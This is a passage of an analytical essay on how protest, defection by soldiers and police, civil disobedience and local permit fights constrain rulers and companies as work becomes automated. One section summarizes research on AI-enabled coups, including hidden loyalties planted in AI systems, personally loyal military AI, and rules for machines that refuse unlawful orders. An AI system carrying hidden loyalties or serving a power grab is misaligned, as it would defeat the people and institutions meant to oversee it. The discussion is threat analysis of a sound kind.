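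The estimate of 12 or 13 votes per protester may be too high, because rain could have made the rallies less effective in other ways. For example, local newspapers printed 20% to 25% fewer articles about the Tea Party that week where it rained. The ratio also cannot apply to protests of every size. Harvard Kennedy School (2025) reports that between 2 million and 4.8 million people took part in more than 2,150 "No Kings" protests against President Trump in 2025. At 12.6 votes each, they would have brought in 25 million to 60 million votes, which is implausible when roughly 110 million to 120 million Americans vote in a midterm election. A rally probably gains the most where it brings together activists who do not yet know each other.

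The Tea Party also had an easy route to power because one of the two major parties already shared most of its aims. Black Americans in the 1960s were a minority whom many white voters opposed, so their case is a harder test of persuasion. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), as summarized by PoliSciData, compared counties near different kinds of Black-led protest. Nonviolent protests were associated with a 1.6% to 2.5% increase in the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties. In 1968, violent protests probably moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%, which may have decided the election.

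Wasow's explanation is that protesters influenced what the news covered and how. Civil rights organizers often scheduled protests for the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. Reports were most sympathetic when police or mobs attacked peaceful protesters. When protesters used violence, coverage turned to crime and disorder. The share of Americans who named civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as quickly.

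This evidence adds to Young's argument that the civil rights movement won by hurting white businesses. The same campaigns often combined boycotts with marches, so they could cost store owners money and win over voters in other states. But many of the nonviolent protests involved sit-ins and other illegal acts, and lawful marches might have attracted less attention. The political scientist Ryan Enos warns in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the findings directly to the present, because racial attitudes have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones.

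Neither the Tea Party nor the civil rights marchers needed to withhold work to change votes. A retired or unemployed person can attend a rally, meet other activists and knock on doors as effectively as an employee. But this kind of protest needs an audience that can vote and a government that voters can remove. Hong Kong's protesters had the audience, and pro-democracy candidates won 81% of the seats in the November 2019 local elections. However, the councils they won had no power to stop the security law that Beijing imposed the following year.

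## When soldiers, police and officials refuse orders

Protesters who cannot vote a ruler out can still bring him down if soldiers, police and officials stop carrying out his orders. Political scientists call this defection, a term that covers more than changing sides. *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics* (Nepstad 2016) describes a scale that runs from loyalty through shirking, partial compliance and desertion to open disobedience and mutiny. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård 2016) defines defection broadly enough to include police who arrive late and look the other way.

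### Why a ruler who needs no workers still needs enforcers

A government that could ignore a general strike would still have to clear protesters from the streets. An unarmed crowd can't defeat an army, but it can win if the army won't fight. Much of what protest gains from autocrats therefore depends on their need for soldiers and police. Chenoweth said in an interview with the Belfer Center that large numbers matter because they can cause shifts in loyalty, and gave the example of Serbia in 2000, where the security forces' loyalty shifted as the opposition converged on Belgrade over a fraudulent election.

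*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways human soldiers and police restrain a government. If the government badly harms the communities its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or let someone else do so. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders.

Both restraints can protect people whose work the state doesn't need, but only narrowly. A soldier who would refuse to fire on pensioners is unlikely to mutiny over a cut to their pensions.

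### How refusal spreads

A soldier who receives an order to shoot has to weigh his conscience against two possible punishments. One comes from the regime if he refuses and it survives. The other comes from its successors if he shoots and it falls. Ignoring everything else, he refuses when:

Moral cost of shooting + (chance the regime falls × punishment for shooting) > chance it survives × punishment for refusing

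Suppose a soldier is ordered to fire on a crowd. If he refuses and the regime survives, it will imprison him for ten years. If he shoots and the regime falls, its successors will imprison him for five. The crowd is made up of people like his own family, and to him firing on them is as bad as four years in prison. He refuses if he thinks the regime has more than a 40% chance of falling, because at 40% either choice is as bad, on average, as six years in prison. A soldier who felt nothing for the crowd would refuse only if he thought the chance was above 67%.

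Soldiers should find it morally harder to act against a crowd that shares their background. In Syria in 2011, most ordinary soldiers were Sunni conscripts, and most of the protesters were also Sunni. Nepstad (2011) describes a soldier who defected when he found unarmed civilians instead of the heavily armed terrorists his commanders had told him he would be fighting.

The wider evidence is weaker than such stories suggest. *Divided loyalty* (Margulies and Johnson 2025) examined more than 36,000 days of protest in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015. It found no evidence that conscript armies were less likely to use violence, and only weak evidence that armies enlisting a larger share of the population were less likely to. Rulers might keep reluctant conscripts in their barracks, which would hide that reluctance from the data, but governments with conscription were more likely to send soldiers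 against protesters. Conscription is a rough measure of soldiers' closeness to protesters, since conscripts may come from a different region or religion. Even so, drawing an army from the general population can't be counted on to deter rulers from using it against protesters.

Doubt about who will win may matter more. Nepstad (2013), in *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, argues that even badly treated troops rarely defect if they expect the regime to survive, and that they judge its strength partly by whether foreign governments support it. How a ruler organizes his forces also affects their expectations. Many autocrats guard against coups by setting up rival forces that watch one another. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that defection was more likely where rulers had used a broad set of such measures, which may explain why regimes that look stable can collapse suddenly.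 By contrast, forces divided by specialty are less likely to defect, according to Dworschak (2020).

Fear of later punishment is less likely to make a policeman refuse orders once he has beaten or shot protesters. He faces a trial if the regime falls, whatever he does next, so he has a reason to keep it in power. Galeotti saw this in Belarus, where the opposition offered officers money and moral support if they resigned, but many felt they had gone too far to stop. Protesters can reduce the problem by promising leniency to anyone who stops now, though victims may object and officers may not believe the promise.

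The first unit to refuse takes the greatest risk and gives everyone else new information. If soldiers put the chance of collapse at 30%, the man in the example above will obey. If one battalion's refusal raises their estimate to 45%, he and everyone like him will refuse, which raises the estimate again. But the process can stop early. Half the soldiers at a base in the Syrian town of Jisr al-Shughour defected in the summer of 2011, yet by the autumn only a few thousand of the army's 220,000 members had defected.

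### Defection and the success of campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) contains the most widely quoted statistic on the subject, that defections made success 46 times more likely in the 94 nonviolent campaigns it analyzed. Defections made no reliable difference to the success of violent campaigns. The study counted a defection only when the execution of orders broke down on a large scale, which excludes scattered desertions.

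The figure of 46 compares the number of successes per failure, not the success rates. Suppose that without defections, one campaign succeeds for every two that fail. With defections, 23 would then succeed for every one that failed. Leaving partial successes aside, the success rate would rise from 33% to 96%.

Such a large effect is reason for caution. Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections up to the end of a campaign, so some soldiers may have left a ruler who had already lost. They acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause, because it does not record the order of events. Defections also occurred in only about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns. They suggest that in many of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians or officials may have abandoned the regime even though the security forces had not.

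Researchers long disagreed about whether nonviolence causes defection. Stephan and Chenoweth expected it to but found no significant effect, while Gates and colleagues reported a strong one. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) offers the explanation that nonviolent campaigns make shirking, public criticism and withdrawal of support more likely. Desertion and switching sides are more common in violent conflicts, so peaceful protesters can mainly hope that the police will stand aside.

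### Arab Spring armies

In 2011 protesters in Tunisia, Egypt and Syria used similar methods, including general strikes, against long-serving rulers. Nepstad attributes the different outcomes largely to how their armies responded.

| Country | What officers had at stake | What the army did | What happened to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Little; the army was small and poor | Its chief refused orders to shoot civilians | Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled on January 14 |
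| Egypt | A business empire, by one estimate up to 40% of the economy | It announced that it would not use force | Hosni Mubarak resigned on February 11 |
| Syria | The privileges of the Alawite minority, which supplied most senior officers | Most units stayed loyal | Bashar al-Assad held on, and civil war followed |

Egypt's officers feared that Mubarak's son Gamal would succeed him and sell off their companies, so the protests gave them a chance to protect their property. In Syria, Alawites made up about 11% of the population but more than 90% of security chiefs and military officers, who expected to lose their position if Assad fell. He stayed in power until rebels drove him out in December 2024.

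Three countries are too few to prove a general rule, and Nepstad acknowledges that foreign pressure also helped remove Ben Ali and Mubarak. But since people went on strike in all three, strikes alone can't explain why only two of the rulers fell. Soldiers who defect to protect their own interests may also keep the power they take from the ruler rather than serve the protesters. In Egypt, some senior officers were talking privately with opposition groups months before the army removed the next president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013.

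### Nepal, September 2025

Nepal's government fell within two days of a march in Kathmandu on September 8. The marchers were school and college students, many in uniform, and young professionals with banners against corruption, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Police fired on them repeatedly, and 19 people died in the capital that day. A BBC investigation found that the police chief had ordered the use of lethal weapons, according to Onlinekhabar's *Police directives led to Gen Z protest deaths, BBC Investigation finds*.

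The next day people set fire to government buildings and attacked politicians. Human Rights Watch's *Nepal* (2025) notes that some of the attackers apparently had no link to the original protest. Police abandoned their posts. The army chief and the heads of four security agencies pressed Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli to step down, and he resigned at 1:30 p.m. The army did not take over security until 10 p.m., and The Kathmandu Post (2025) reported that 54 people died in those eight and a half hours.

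Strikes can hardly have forced Oli out, because he resigned less than 29 hours after the first gathering. The police probably left out of fear of the crowd rather than sympathy, since they had been shooting at it a day earlier.

Oli lost the army's protection, but it is harder to judge whether the army was unwilling to defend him or merely slow. Nepal's human rights commission criticized the army for mobilizing late after Kathmandu's chief district officer had asked for help, according to Khabarhub's *NHRC raises serious questions over Army’s role during Gen-Z protests*. A judicial commission found that commanders at the government's headquarters and the president's residence had failed to protect those sites, according to Nepal News' *Here’s what the Karki Commission said* (2026).

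### Madagascar, October 2025

Young people in Madagascar began protesting on September 25. The UN counted at least 22 deaths in the following weeks, a figure President Andry Rajoelina disputed. On October 11, soldiers from the CAPSAT unit left their barracks in the capital and urged other forces to "refuse orders to shoot". They clashed with gendarmes, then drove into the city center, where the crowd cheered them, according to DW.

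The next day CAPSAT declared that it controlled all the armed forces, and it installed a new military chief. According to DW's *Madagascar* (2025), Rajoelina had reportedly fled the country by October 13. Protesters had kept up the pressure for more than two weeks, but soldiers removed him by refusing orders.

AFP's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* (2025) described CAPSAT as a contingent of administrative and technical officers. It had played a major part in the 2009 coup that first brought Rajoelina to power, so other soldiers had reason to think it could succeed again. The young protesters who removed Rajoelina did not choose his successor. Within a week of the mutiny, one of CAPSAT's colonels, Michael Randrianirina, was president.

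### Belarus, 2020

Belarus had larger protests than either country, but its ruler survived them. After President Alexander Lukashenko claimed 80% of the vote in August 2020, hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated, including about 200,000 in Minsk on August 16. Some policemen filmed themselves throwing their uniforms in the trash, and the interior minister apologized for attacks on protesters. But the security forces as a whole kept obeying orders. Shraibman (2020), in *Lukashenko's Vicious Circle*, credits their support with saving the president.

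*Why the 2020 Belarusian Protests Failed to Oust Lukashenka* (Way and Tolvin, 2023) compares Belarus with Ukraine, where crowds repeatedly occupied the center of the capital until the leadership split. In Minsk, riot police quickly drove people out of the squares, so Lukashenko never had to order his men to clear a large camp. Protesters could also lose their jobs or university places, because the Belarusian state controlled far more of the economy than Ukraine's did. Russian support gave officers another reason to expect Lukashenko to survive. When staff at state television went on strike, Russian presenters replaced them.

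Workers tried to use their leverage. The 30 largest state companies affected by the protests produced 27% of Belarus's output, according to the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation. But most of the actions were short gatherings of 50 to 500 people, often outside working hours, and they rarely shut down a plant. Managers fired some participants and threatened others. Shraibman said in Global Voices' *Belarusian labour activists pressured as political crisis drags on* (2020) that a longer and wider strike would have been a very serious threat.

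LeftEast is more doubtful. It argues that dismissing even a third of the workers might have relieved the government for a while, because it was paying to keep them employed. The owner of an overstaffed factory, like the owner of an automated one, can lose many workers without losing much output. Belarusians never organized a strike large enough to settle the disagreement, but their experience does show that huge protests and some labor unrest can fail when the police remain loyal and the ruler has a foreign backer.

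### Which coercive work machines can do in 2026

Enforcing a ruler's orders involves finding opponents, deciding whom to punish, dispersing crowds, making arrests and guarding prisoners. Of these tasks, finding opponents is the most automated.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts. After unrest, local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI, which reduced later unrest. The contracts also helped the companies develop new products, so protests indirectly helped fund better surveillance.

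The study measures what cameras achieve alongside a large human police force, so it does not show that cameras could replace one. But surveillance can make defection less likely even if it replaces no soldiers. If the police use it to identify organizers and arrest them at home, no crowd forms and no unit has to decide whether to shoot. Two officers sent to arrest someone at home also face a much easier choice than conscripts ordered to shoot at their neighbors.

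Democracies use similar tools. British police expanded their use of live facial recognition vans in 2025, according to news reports cited in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026). The software compares passersby's faces with a list of wanted people, but an officer has to stop and question anyone it matches. In armies, likewise, software suggests targets and some drones can steer themselves over the last part of a flight, but people launch, supply and repair the drones and usually approve the attack.

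Controlling a crowd without killing people is harder to automate than killing them. Police have to push, carry, handcuff and search people who are struggling or hurt, then transport and guard them. A ruler whose machines could only watch and shoot would still need people to make most arrests, or would have to use deadly force more often and risk losing his remaining supporters.

Refusal by officials is likely to lose its effect before refusal by riot police, because office work is easier for AI than riot policing. A clerk can refuse to compile a list of people to arrest, and a censor can let an article through, but software can already do much of both jobs.

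Partial automation could also make the remaining soldiers more obedient. Soldiers defect when they think the regime might fall, and a refusal by half the army threatens a ruler less if drones can do that half's work. In the earlier example, if drones cut the chance of collapse from 45% to 30%, the soldier obeys again, even though drones have not replaced him.

### Coups without accomplices

Soldiers and officials can also refuse to help someone seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the many people a plotter now needs to plan a coup, carry it out and keep the country running afterward. Davidson discussed the argument in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

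The three describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could deploy military systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the government later buys. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that existing dictators could use fully loyal robots and drones to suppress any uprising.

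For now, a coup that relied mainly on machines would fail because machines can't hold buildings and guard prisoners. But the danger could begin well before armies are fully automated, since plotters don't need to replace a whole army. CAPSAT was a single unit, and it succeeded because most other soldiers did not resist. A small automated force could succeed in the same way if everyone else expected it to win.

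### Technicians and commanders

One reply is that automated forces will still need people to repair the drones, run the data centers and give the orders. CAPSAT's part in Madagascar suggests technical staff can be decisive. Maintenance workers who refused to charge a police drone fleet's batteries would have far more leverage than the same number of riot police who refused orders.

A small force may be less likely to refuse orders because the ruler can reward each member generously. A bonus of $1 million each would cost $100 billion for 100,000 soldiers, but only $500 million for 500 technicians and commanders. He could also choose them from his own clan or hire them abroad, and watch each one closely. Nepstad found that troops who benefit from a regime are more likely to stay loyal, and these would be the best-paid troops in the country.

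A refusal to make repairs also takes time to have an effect. Callers barely noticed the AT&T strike of 1983 in its first days, but an uprising can be decided faster than that, as in Nepal, where the government fell in less than 29 hours. If technicians only stopped repairing drones, the drones might keep working until the police had cleared the streets. To stop them in time, the technicians would have to disable them immediately, which takes more courage than staying home and is easier for a government to punish.

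Automation would remove ordinary soldiers, who have the most in common with protesters. Commanders could still refuse orders, and their decisions would matter more. But in Egypt and Syria, senior officers decided whether to obey based on their property and privileges.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Another reply is that machines could be better than soldiers at refusing. Lawmakers could require every military and police system to reject orders to attack peaceful protesters or help with a coup. Davidson and his coauthors recommend such rules, along with independent checks for hidden loyalties. Soldiers may hesitate to refuse because they fear prison or want to see who is winning, but these reasons wouldn't apply to such a system. Human conscience is also an unreliable safeguard, since it didn't stop the Nepali police from shooting into a crowd of students.

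A president who controls the software could order engineers to change the rule meant to restrain him, and armies will want a way to override a system that refuses a lawful order in battle. The protection therefore depends on who can change or override the rule. If changes required approval from a court and the legislature, and several companies supplied the systems, a plotter would again need many people's cooperation. A democracy could set this up while its institutions still work.

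It would do little for people who already live under a dictator. He can write the law himself, declare a protest illegal and buy systems without such limits. Lukashenko's police did not need an unlawful order to arrest thousands of people, since the government decided what was lawful.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that automation may still disappoint dictators, because autonomous AI agents could break the law or act against the regime in ways it cannot prevent, and because automation leaves the regime with more discontented citizens. Unreliable machines would be a risk for a ruler, but he can test a drone thousands of times before trusting it with a crowd, which he can't do with a conscript. A malfunction is also as likely to harm protesters as to spare them because, unlike most soldiers' refusals to shoot, it doesn't depend on who is in the crowd.

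Hackers might take control of an automated force's weapons and turn them against its owner. That would be a kind of defection, but a foreign government or a small group of experts could do this much more easily than street protesters.

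## Civil disobedience, blockades and legal obstruction

People who break the law in protest may hope to persuade the public, or to make a policy too expensive to carry out. Even people with no job, little money and few sympathizers can obstruct a policy, as long as they can reach a place worth blocking and are willing to risk arrest. Residents can also obstruct a project legally, by getting a court or a town council to hold up its permits.

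### Civil and uncivil disobedience

The philosopher John Rawls gave the most influential definition of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious act that breaks the law, usually to change a law or government policy. Protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice by arguing that the government has violated principles most citizens already accept. They act openly and accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the law in general. They need not break the law they object to, so someone can trespass to protest a war.

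Rawls was writing about a democracy that is already nearly just. He believed civil disobedience was justified only against clear and serious injustice, and normally only after legal appeals had failed. In his view, it might warn the majority but was not itself a threat.

This account suits people without economic leverage, because a citizen can appeal to justice whether or not anyone needs her work. But it leaves out much of what protesters do, such as leaking information anonymously, which is not public, or blocking a highway until the government pays them, which is a threat rather than an appeal to justice.

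In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), the philosopher Candice Delmas argues that "uncivil" disobedience, which may be secret, evasive, offensive or even violent, can also be justified. Philosophers have often argued that people should obey the law out of fairness or a duty to support just institutions or help others in danger. Delmas replies that where the law is unjust, the same duties can require people to break it. For example, someone who hides a migrant from deportation can help only if the police do not find out. She still expects people who disobey to respect the interests of others and avoid needless harm.

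Delmas's account fits more of the history of resistance, but it gives up a useful check. Anyone can be sincerely wrong about justice, and people who expect to go to prison for an act have a strong reason to think it over first.

### Persuasion, coercion and the difference from a strike

Many protests both persuade and coerce. In 1960, Black students in the American South sat down at lunch counters that served only white customers. They appealed to the public's sense of justice, but they also occupied seats that paying customers would have used, so the stores would have sold fewer lunches even if no newspaper had reported the sit-ins. Martin Luther King Jr. defended this combination in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), writing that direct action creates a crisis so that a community that has refused to negotiate has to face the issue.

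Coercion can also undermine persuasion. A driver stuck behind a blockade is a voter too, and may blame the people sitting in the road.

A blockade, unlike a strike, can hurt a target that needs nothing from the people who take part. An automated warehouse with no employees still needs trucks to come and go, and 50 people sitting in front of its only gate can stop them. Automation does not reduce the loss from such a blockade and may increase it, because a warehouse that runs day and night loses more per blocked day than one that closes in the evening.

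Police can end a blockade much more easily than a strike, because they can carry people away from a gate but can't make a skilled worker do her job well. Blockaders therefore depend more than strikers on how far the police are willing to go.

### Disruption by poor people

The best-known argument for disruption is *Poor People's Movements* (1977), by Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, two American scholars who also helped organize welfare recipients. It argues that poor people in the United States won concessions by causing disorder, and lost influence when their leaders turned to building large membership organizations.

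In their account, people have leverage when they stop playing the part an institution expects of them. How much leverage they have depends on whether others need what they withhold, whether those people have anything to concede, and whether the protesters can protect themselves from reprisals. Some poor people have so little connection with any institution that the only thing they can withhold is public order.

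In the early 1930s, crowds of unemployed people in New York and Chicago carried evicted families' furniture back into their homes and occupied relief offices until officials gave them money. In August 1931, Chicago police killed three people in a crowd resisting an eviction, and the mayor suspended evictions for a time. Cities that could not afford more relief appealed to Washington for help, and in 1933 Congress approved $500 million for relief. Leaders of the unemployed then put more of their effort into a national organization and lobbying. In 1935 the federal government replaced its direct relief payments with public jobs for only some of the unemployed.

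Poor families, many headed by Black women, used similar methods in the 1960s. They applied for welfare in much larger numbers and held sit-ins at welfare offices. The number of families on the main federal program rose from about 745,000 in 1960 to about 3 million in 1972. The National Welfare Rights Organization had only about 25,000 dues-paying members at its peak, so most of the new recipients did not belong to it. Piven and Cloward had hoped the cost would force Congress to introduce a guaranteed income, but Congress never did.

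It is hard to tell how much of this the protesters caused, because a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933 and a new president had just taken office promising help. The political scientist Robert Albritton tested the argument on the welfare growth of the 1960s, found little support for it, and thought changes in federal law were a better explanation. Piven and Cloward also believed that disorder works best when politicians are unsure of their majorities. If so, the unemployed could win concessions without having jobs, but only from a government that worried about the next election.

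### From production to circulation

Joshua Clover, a poet and literary scholar, argued in *Riot. Strike. Riot* (2016) that where people fight depends on how they take part in the economy. In eighteenth-century England, crowds seized grain or stopped merchants from taking it out of town when bread became too expensive. Once factories brought workers together, the strike became the main form of struggle. Since the 1970s, Clover argued, rich economies have needed fewer industrial workers, and riots and blockades have returned. Strikers fight over the price of their labor in production. People without steady work still depend on shops and roads, so they fight in circulation, meaning the transport and sale of goods.

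Clover's American examples include the crowd that shut down the port of Oakland in November 2011. Most of the crowd did not work there, but the port was easy to block because it depended on trucks reaching its gates.

The claim goes too far as a description of the present, because workers at Hyundai and Samsung Biologics stopped production in 2026, and the people who move goods can also strike. It is more useful as a prediction of where people will fight after they lose their jobs, though it doesn't predict whether they will win.

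### The Argentine piqueteros

Argentina is the clearest case of unemployed people winning money through blockades. In the early 1990s the government privatized YPF, the state oil company, which then laid off most of its workers. The layoffs devastated Cutral Có and Plaza Huincul, two neighboring oil towns in Patagonia. In June 1996 their residents blocked the highways for about a week. A judge arrived with several hundred gendarmes to clear the road, found thousands of people waiting, and withdrew. The provincial governor then came to negotiate.

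Unemployed people elsewhere copied the method, and Argentines called them piqueteros, or picketers. The research center Nueva Mayoría counted 140 roadblocks in 1997, 514 in 2000 and 2,336 in 2002. The piqueteros mainly demanded places in work programs. The first large program, Trabajar, paid up to 200 pesos a month, then worth $200, for temporary work on community projects. In 2002, with more than a fifth of the workforce unemployed, the government created a much larger program for unemployed heads of household. It paid 150 pesos a month and reached about 2 million people within a year or so, in a country of about 37 million.

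Protest also affected who received the money. In *Partisanship and Protest* (2006), Rebecca Weitz-Shapiro found that roadblocks helped explain how work programs were distributed among provinces. Candelaria Garay's *Social Policy and Collective Action* (2007) showed how the programs in turn encouraged protest. Unemployed people had shared few demands before, but now they could ask for a specific number of places in the programs, and neighborhood associations could run the projects. A group that won places could show its neighbors that roadblocks worked.

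Garay's account makes the statistics harder to interpret, because money may have led to roadblocks as well as resulted from them. The blockades were also not the only pressure behind the 2002 program, which followed an economic collapse and riots that had helped to drive President Fernando de la Rúa from office in December 2001. But he fell partly because officials feared street protests, and five years of protests by the unemployed had contributed to that fear.

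Critics argue that the government paid little to quiet the protests. The payment stayed at 150 pesos while prices rose, leaving many families below the poverty line. Some organizations gave places in the program to people who attended their marches, which made members dependent on their leaders. After 2003, President Néstor Kirchner gave several piquetero leaders government posts, and their groups largely stopped blocking roads.

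The criticism is fair, but the piqueteros had nearly nothing to bargain with except an end to their blockades. Families with no other income received cash, and in 2009 the government introduced a more lasting allowance for the children of unemployed and informal workers. The bargain's weakness is that a government has less reason to keep paying once the roads are clear, as Piven and Cloward would have predicted.

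### Local opposition to data centers

Companies that need few workers still need a place for their machines. Data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, need land, water, electricity and permits. Neighbors across the United States who worry about electricity bills, water and noise have tried to stop data centers, usually by opposing permits rather than by blocking roads.

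Local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 data center projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to figures that Fortune (2026) took from Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion. According to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), that was still more than half of the large projects the researchers had started tracking in those months, and 843 groups in 49 states were opposing data centers.

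These totals combine canceled projects with delayed ones. Relae, a company that counts only cancellations due to community opposition, found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. The canceled projects were worth about $64 billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally rejected seven of them and stopped four with zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five.

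Many local governments have also adopted moratoria, which pause all new data centers while officials study the effects and write rules. Local governments get this authority from the police power, the general power of US states to protect public health, safety and welfare. States delegate part of it to cities and counties, mostly through zoning laws. Bommarito (2026) explains in *Moratorium Nation* that courts usually defer to such decisions and ask only whether reasonable people could disagree about them. Officials therefore need not prove that a data center would cause harm.

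According to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*, a local government that pauses data center construction usually has to explain why it needs the pause, set an end date and treat similar projects alike. State laws often limit a moratorium to a year. Ypsilanti, Michigan, paused permits for 60 days, and Eagan, Minnesota, for a year. The US Constitution also requires governments to pay for property they take, and a long enough ban could count as taking it. A local government can reduce this risk by keeping the pause short and exempting projects that have already applied.

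By April 2026, at least 222 communities in 30 states had paused data centers, solar farms, wind turbines or large batteries, and most of the pauses applied to data centers. Many of the texts look easy to challenge. Of the 348 that Bommarito analyzed, 59% did not define what was banned and 77% contained no exemptions. The solar and wind bans also show that neighbors can use this power against almost anything, including projects that most of the country wants.

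A moratorium is most useful when waiting costs the developer more than leaving. Suppose a company has borrowed $400 million at 6% interest for a site, so each month of delay costs it $2 million. If moving to another county would cost $20 million, the company will wait out any pause it expects to last less than ten months. It would pay $4 million to wait out a 60-day pause, but would leave if it expected the pause to last two years.

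Some governments now act before a developer arrives. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that Independence County, Arkansas, where nobody had proposed a data center, banned them through 2031 because of its limited water supply. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring town across the Minnesota border. Acting early makes sense because residents have the most leverage before construction. Moratoria generally don't apply to existing data centers, and a company that has its permits no longer needs much from the town.

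### How much the opposition slows construction

Data center moratoria have so far had little effect on total computing power. In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a project-by-project audit of more than 300 local moratoria and found that they were likely to delay only three projects, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) That was about 11% of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoria. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to come online nationwide in 2027. Most moratoria did not apply to the site, permit or timeline of nearby projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The audit left out a pause ordered by the Texas state government.

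Two things may help reconcile this with the large dollar figures. Relae's list suggests that officials stop more projects by rejecting individual applications than by banning all such projects. Many blocked projects also might not have been built anyway. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* reported about 600 gigawatts of proposed data centers still looking for electricity, and only 183 gigawatts with signed construction or supply agreements. It named access to electricity as the biggest obstacle to building and local opposition as one of several smaller ones.

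The opposition may matter more where it reaches state governments. In July 2026, New York's governor paused certain state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) noted that the order set no deadline for the environmental study required before permitting can resume. But the order did not pause local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit might still go ahead.

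Residents can delay a data center next to their homes, but that power does little for people who object to what its computers do. A town can only refuse the site, or bargain over taxes, water and electricity bills before approving it. It can't make an AI company share its profits with laid-off workers in another state.

### Direct action against AI companies

Members of Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent ban on AI more capable than people, repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors charged several of them, who planned to argue that they had broken a minor law to prevent the much greater harm they feared from AI. In November 2025 an investigator for their public defender served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena while he was on stage.

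In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked DeepMind to promise to stop releasing more advanced models if its competitors did the same. The fasts ended without either company agreeing to stop.

These actions did little to disrupt the companies. Programmers can work from home when someone blocks the door, and the computers are in another state. The activists were therefore relying on persuasion, and a trial or a fast can at least attract press coverage. A hunger strike also depends on somebody caring whether the striker lives, so it works better against a company that wants to look responsible.

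### Rerouting, penalties and higher authorities

A target can limit the damage from a blockade by going around it. In February 2022, opponents of Canada's vaccine rules blocked the Ambassador Bridge between Detroit and Windsor, which carries about a quarter of the trade between the two countries, for nearly a week before police reopened it. The crowd was fairly small, but carmakers on both sides of the border had to cut production. Some trucks got through by taking another bridge about 60 miles away. Companies that fear blockades can pay for a second route or larger stocks in advance.

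Data centers are harder to move once built, but a company can choose a remote site at the start, because computers that train AI models do not have to be near the models' users. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that in the spring of 2026, commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a data center project despite local protests. The project covers 40,000 acres, more than twice the size of Manhattan. A thinly populated county has fewer people to block a road or fill a council meeting. But a remote data center still needs power lines, which often cross land where people live.

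Governments can also increase the legal risks of obstruction. Britain created new offenses for locking oneself to objects or disrupting major roads. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a founder of the climate group Just Stop Oil, to five years in prison for helping to plan a protest that stopped traffic on the motorway around London. An appeal court later reduced the sentence to four years. Prosecutors had estimated the economic damage at £765,000 or more, a small sum for a national economy, so the sentence was probably meant to deter others.

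Governments can also threaten to cut off protesters who live on state payments. In December 2023 the government of Argentina's new president, Javier Milei, announced that welfare recipients who blocked streets would lose their benefits. The piqueteros had used roadblocks to win such payments.

Legal obstruction avoids prison, but higher authorities can overrule it. In December 2016, after months of protest led by the Standing Rock Sioux, the US Army refused a permit for the Dakota Access oil pipeline. President Trump took office the next month and had the decision reversed, and oil was flowing by June 2017. Similar disputes have already arisen over data centers. Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion project, but the developer sued, the local government settled, and construction began within weeks of the vote, Fortune reported. In Texas, another developer is demanding $100 million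 over a county moratorium, according to Napoli Shkolnik's *Data Center Bans & Moratoriums*. A rural county might give in to such a claim even if it expected to win.

State legislatures can take away local governments' power to restrict data centers. West Virginia bars its cities and counties from limiting large data centers in any way, and courts in Virginia and Pennsylvania have ruled that local governments there lack authority to adopt moratoria. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, had to require special approval for each project instead, which is slower. The federal government could override local bans everywhere, as it has done for some gas pipelines, according to Bracewell (2026).

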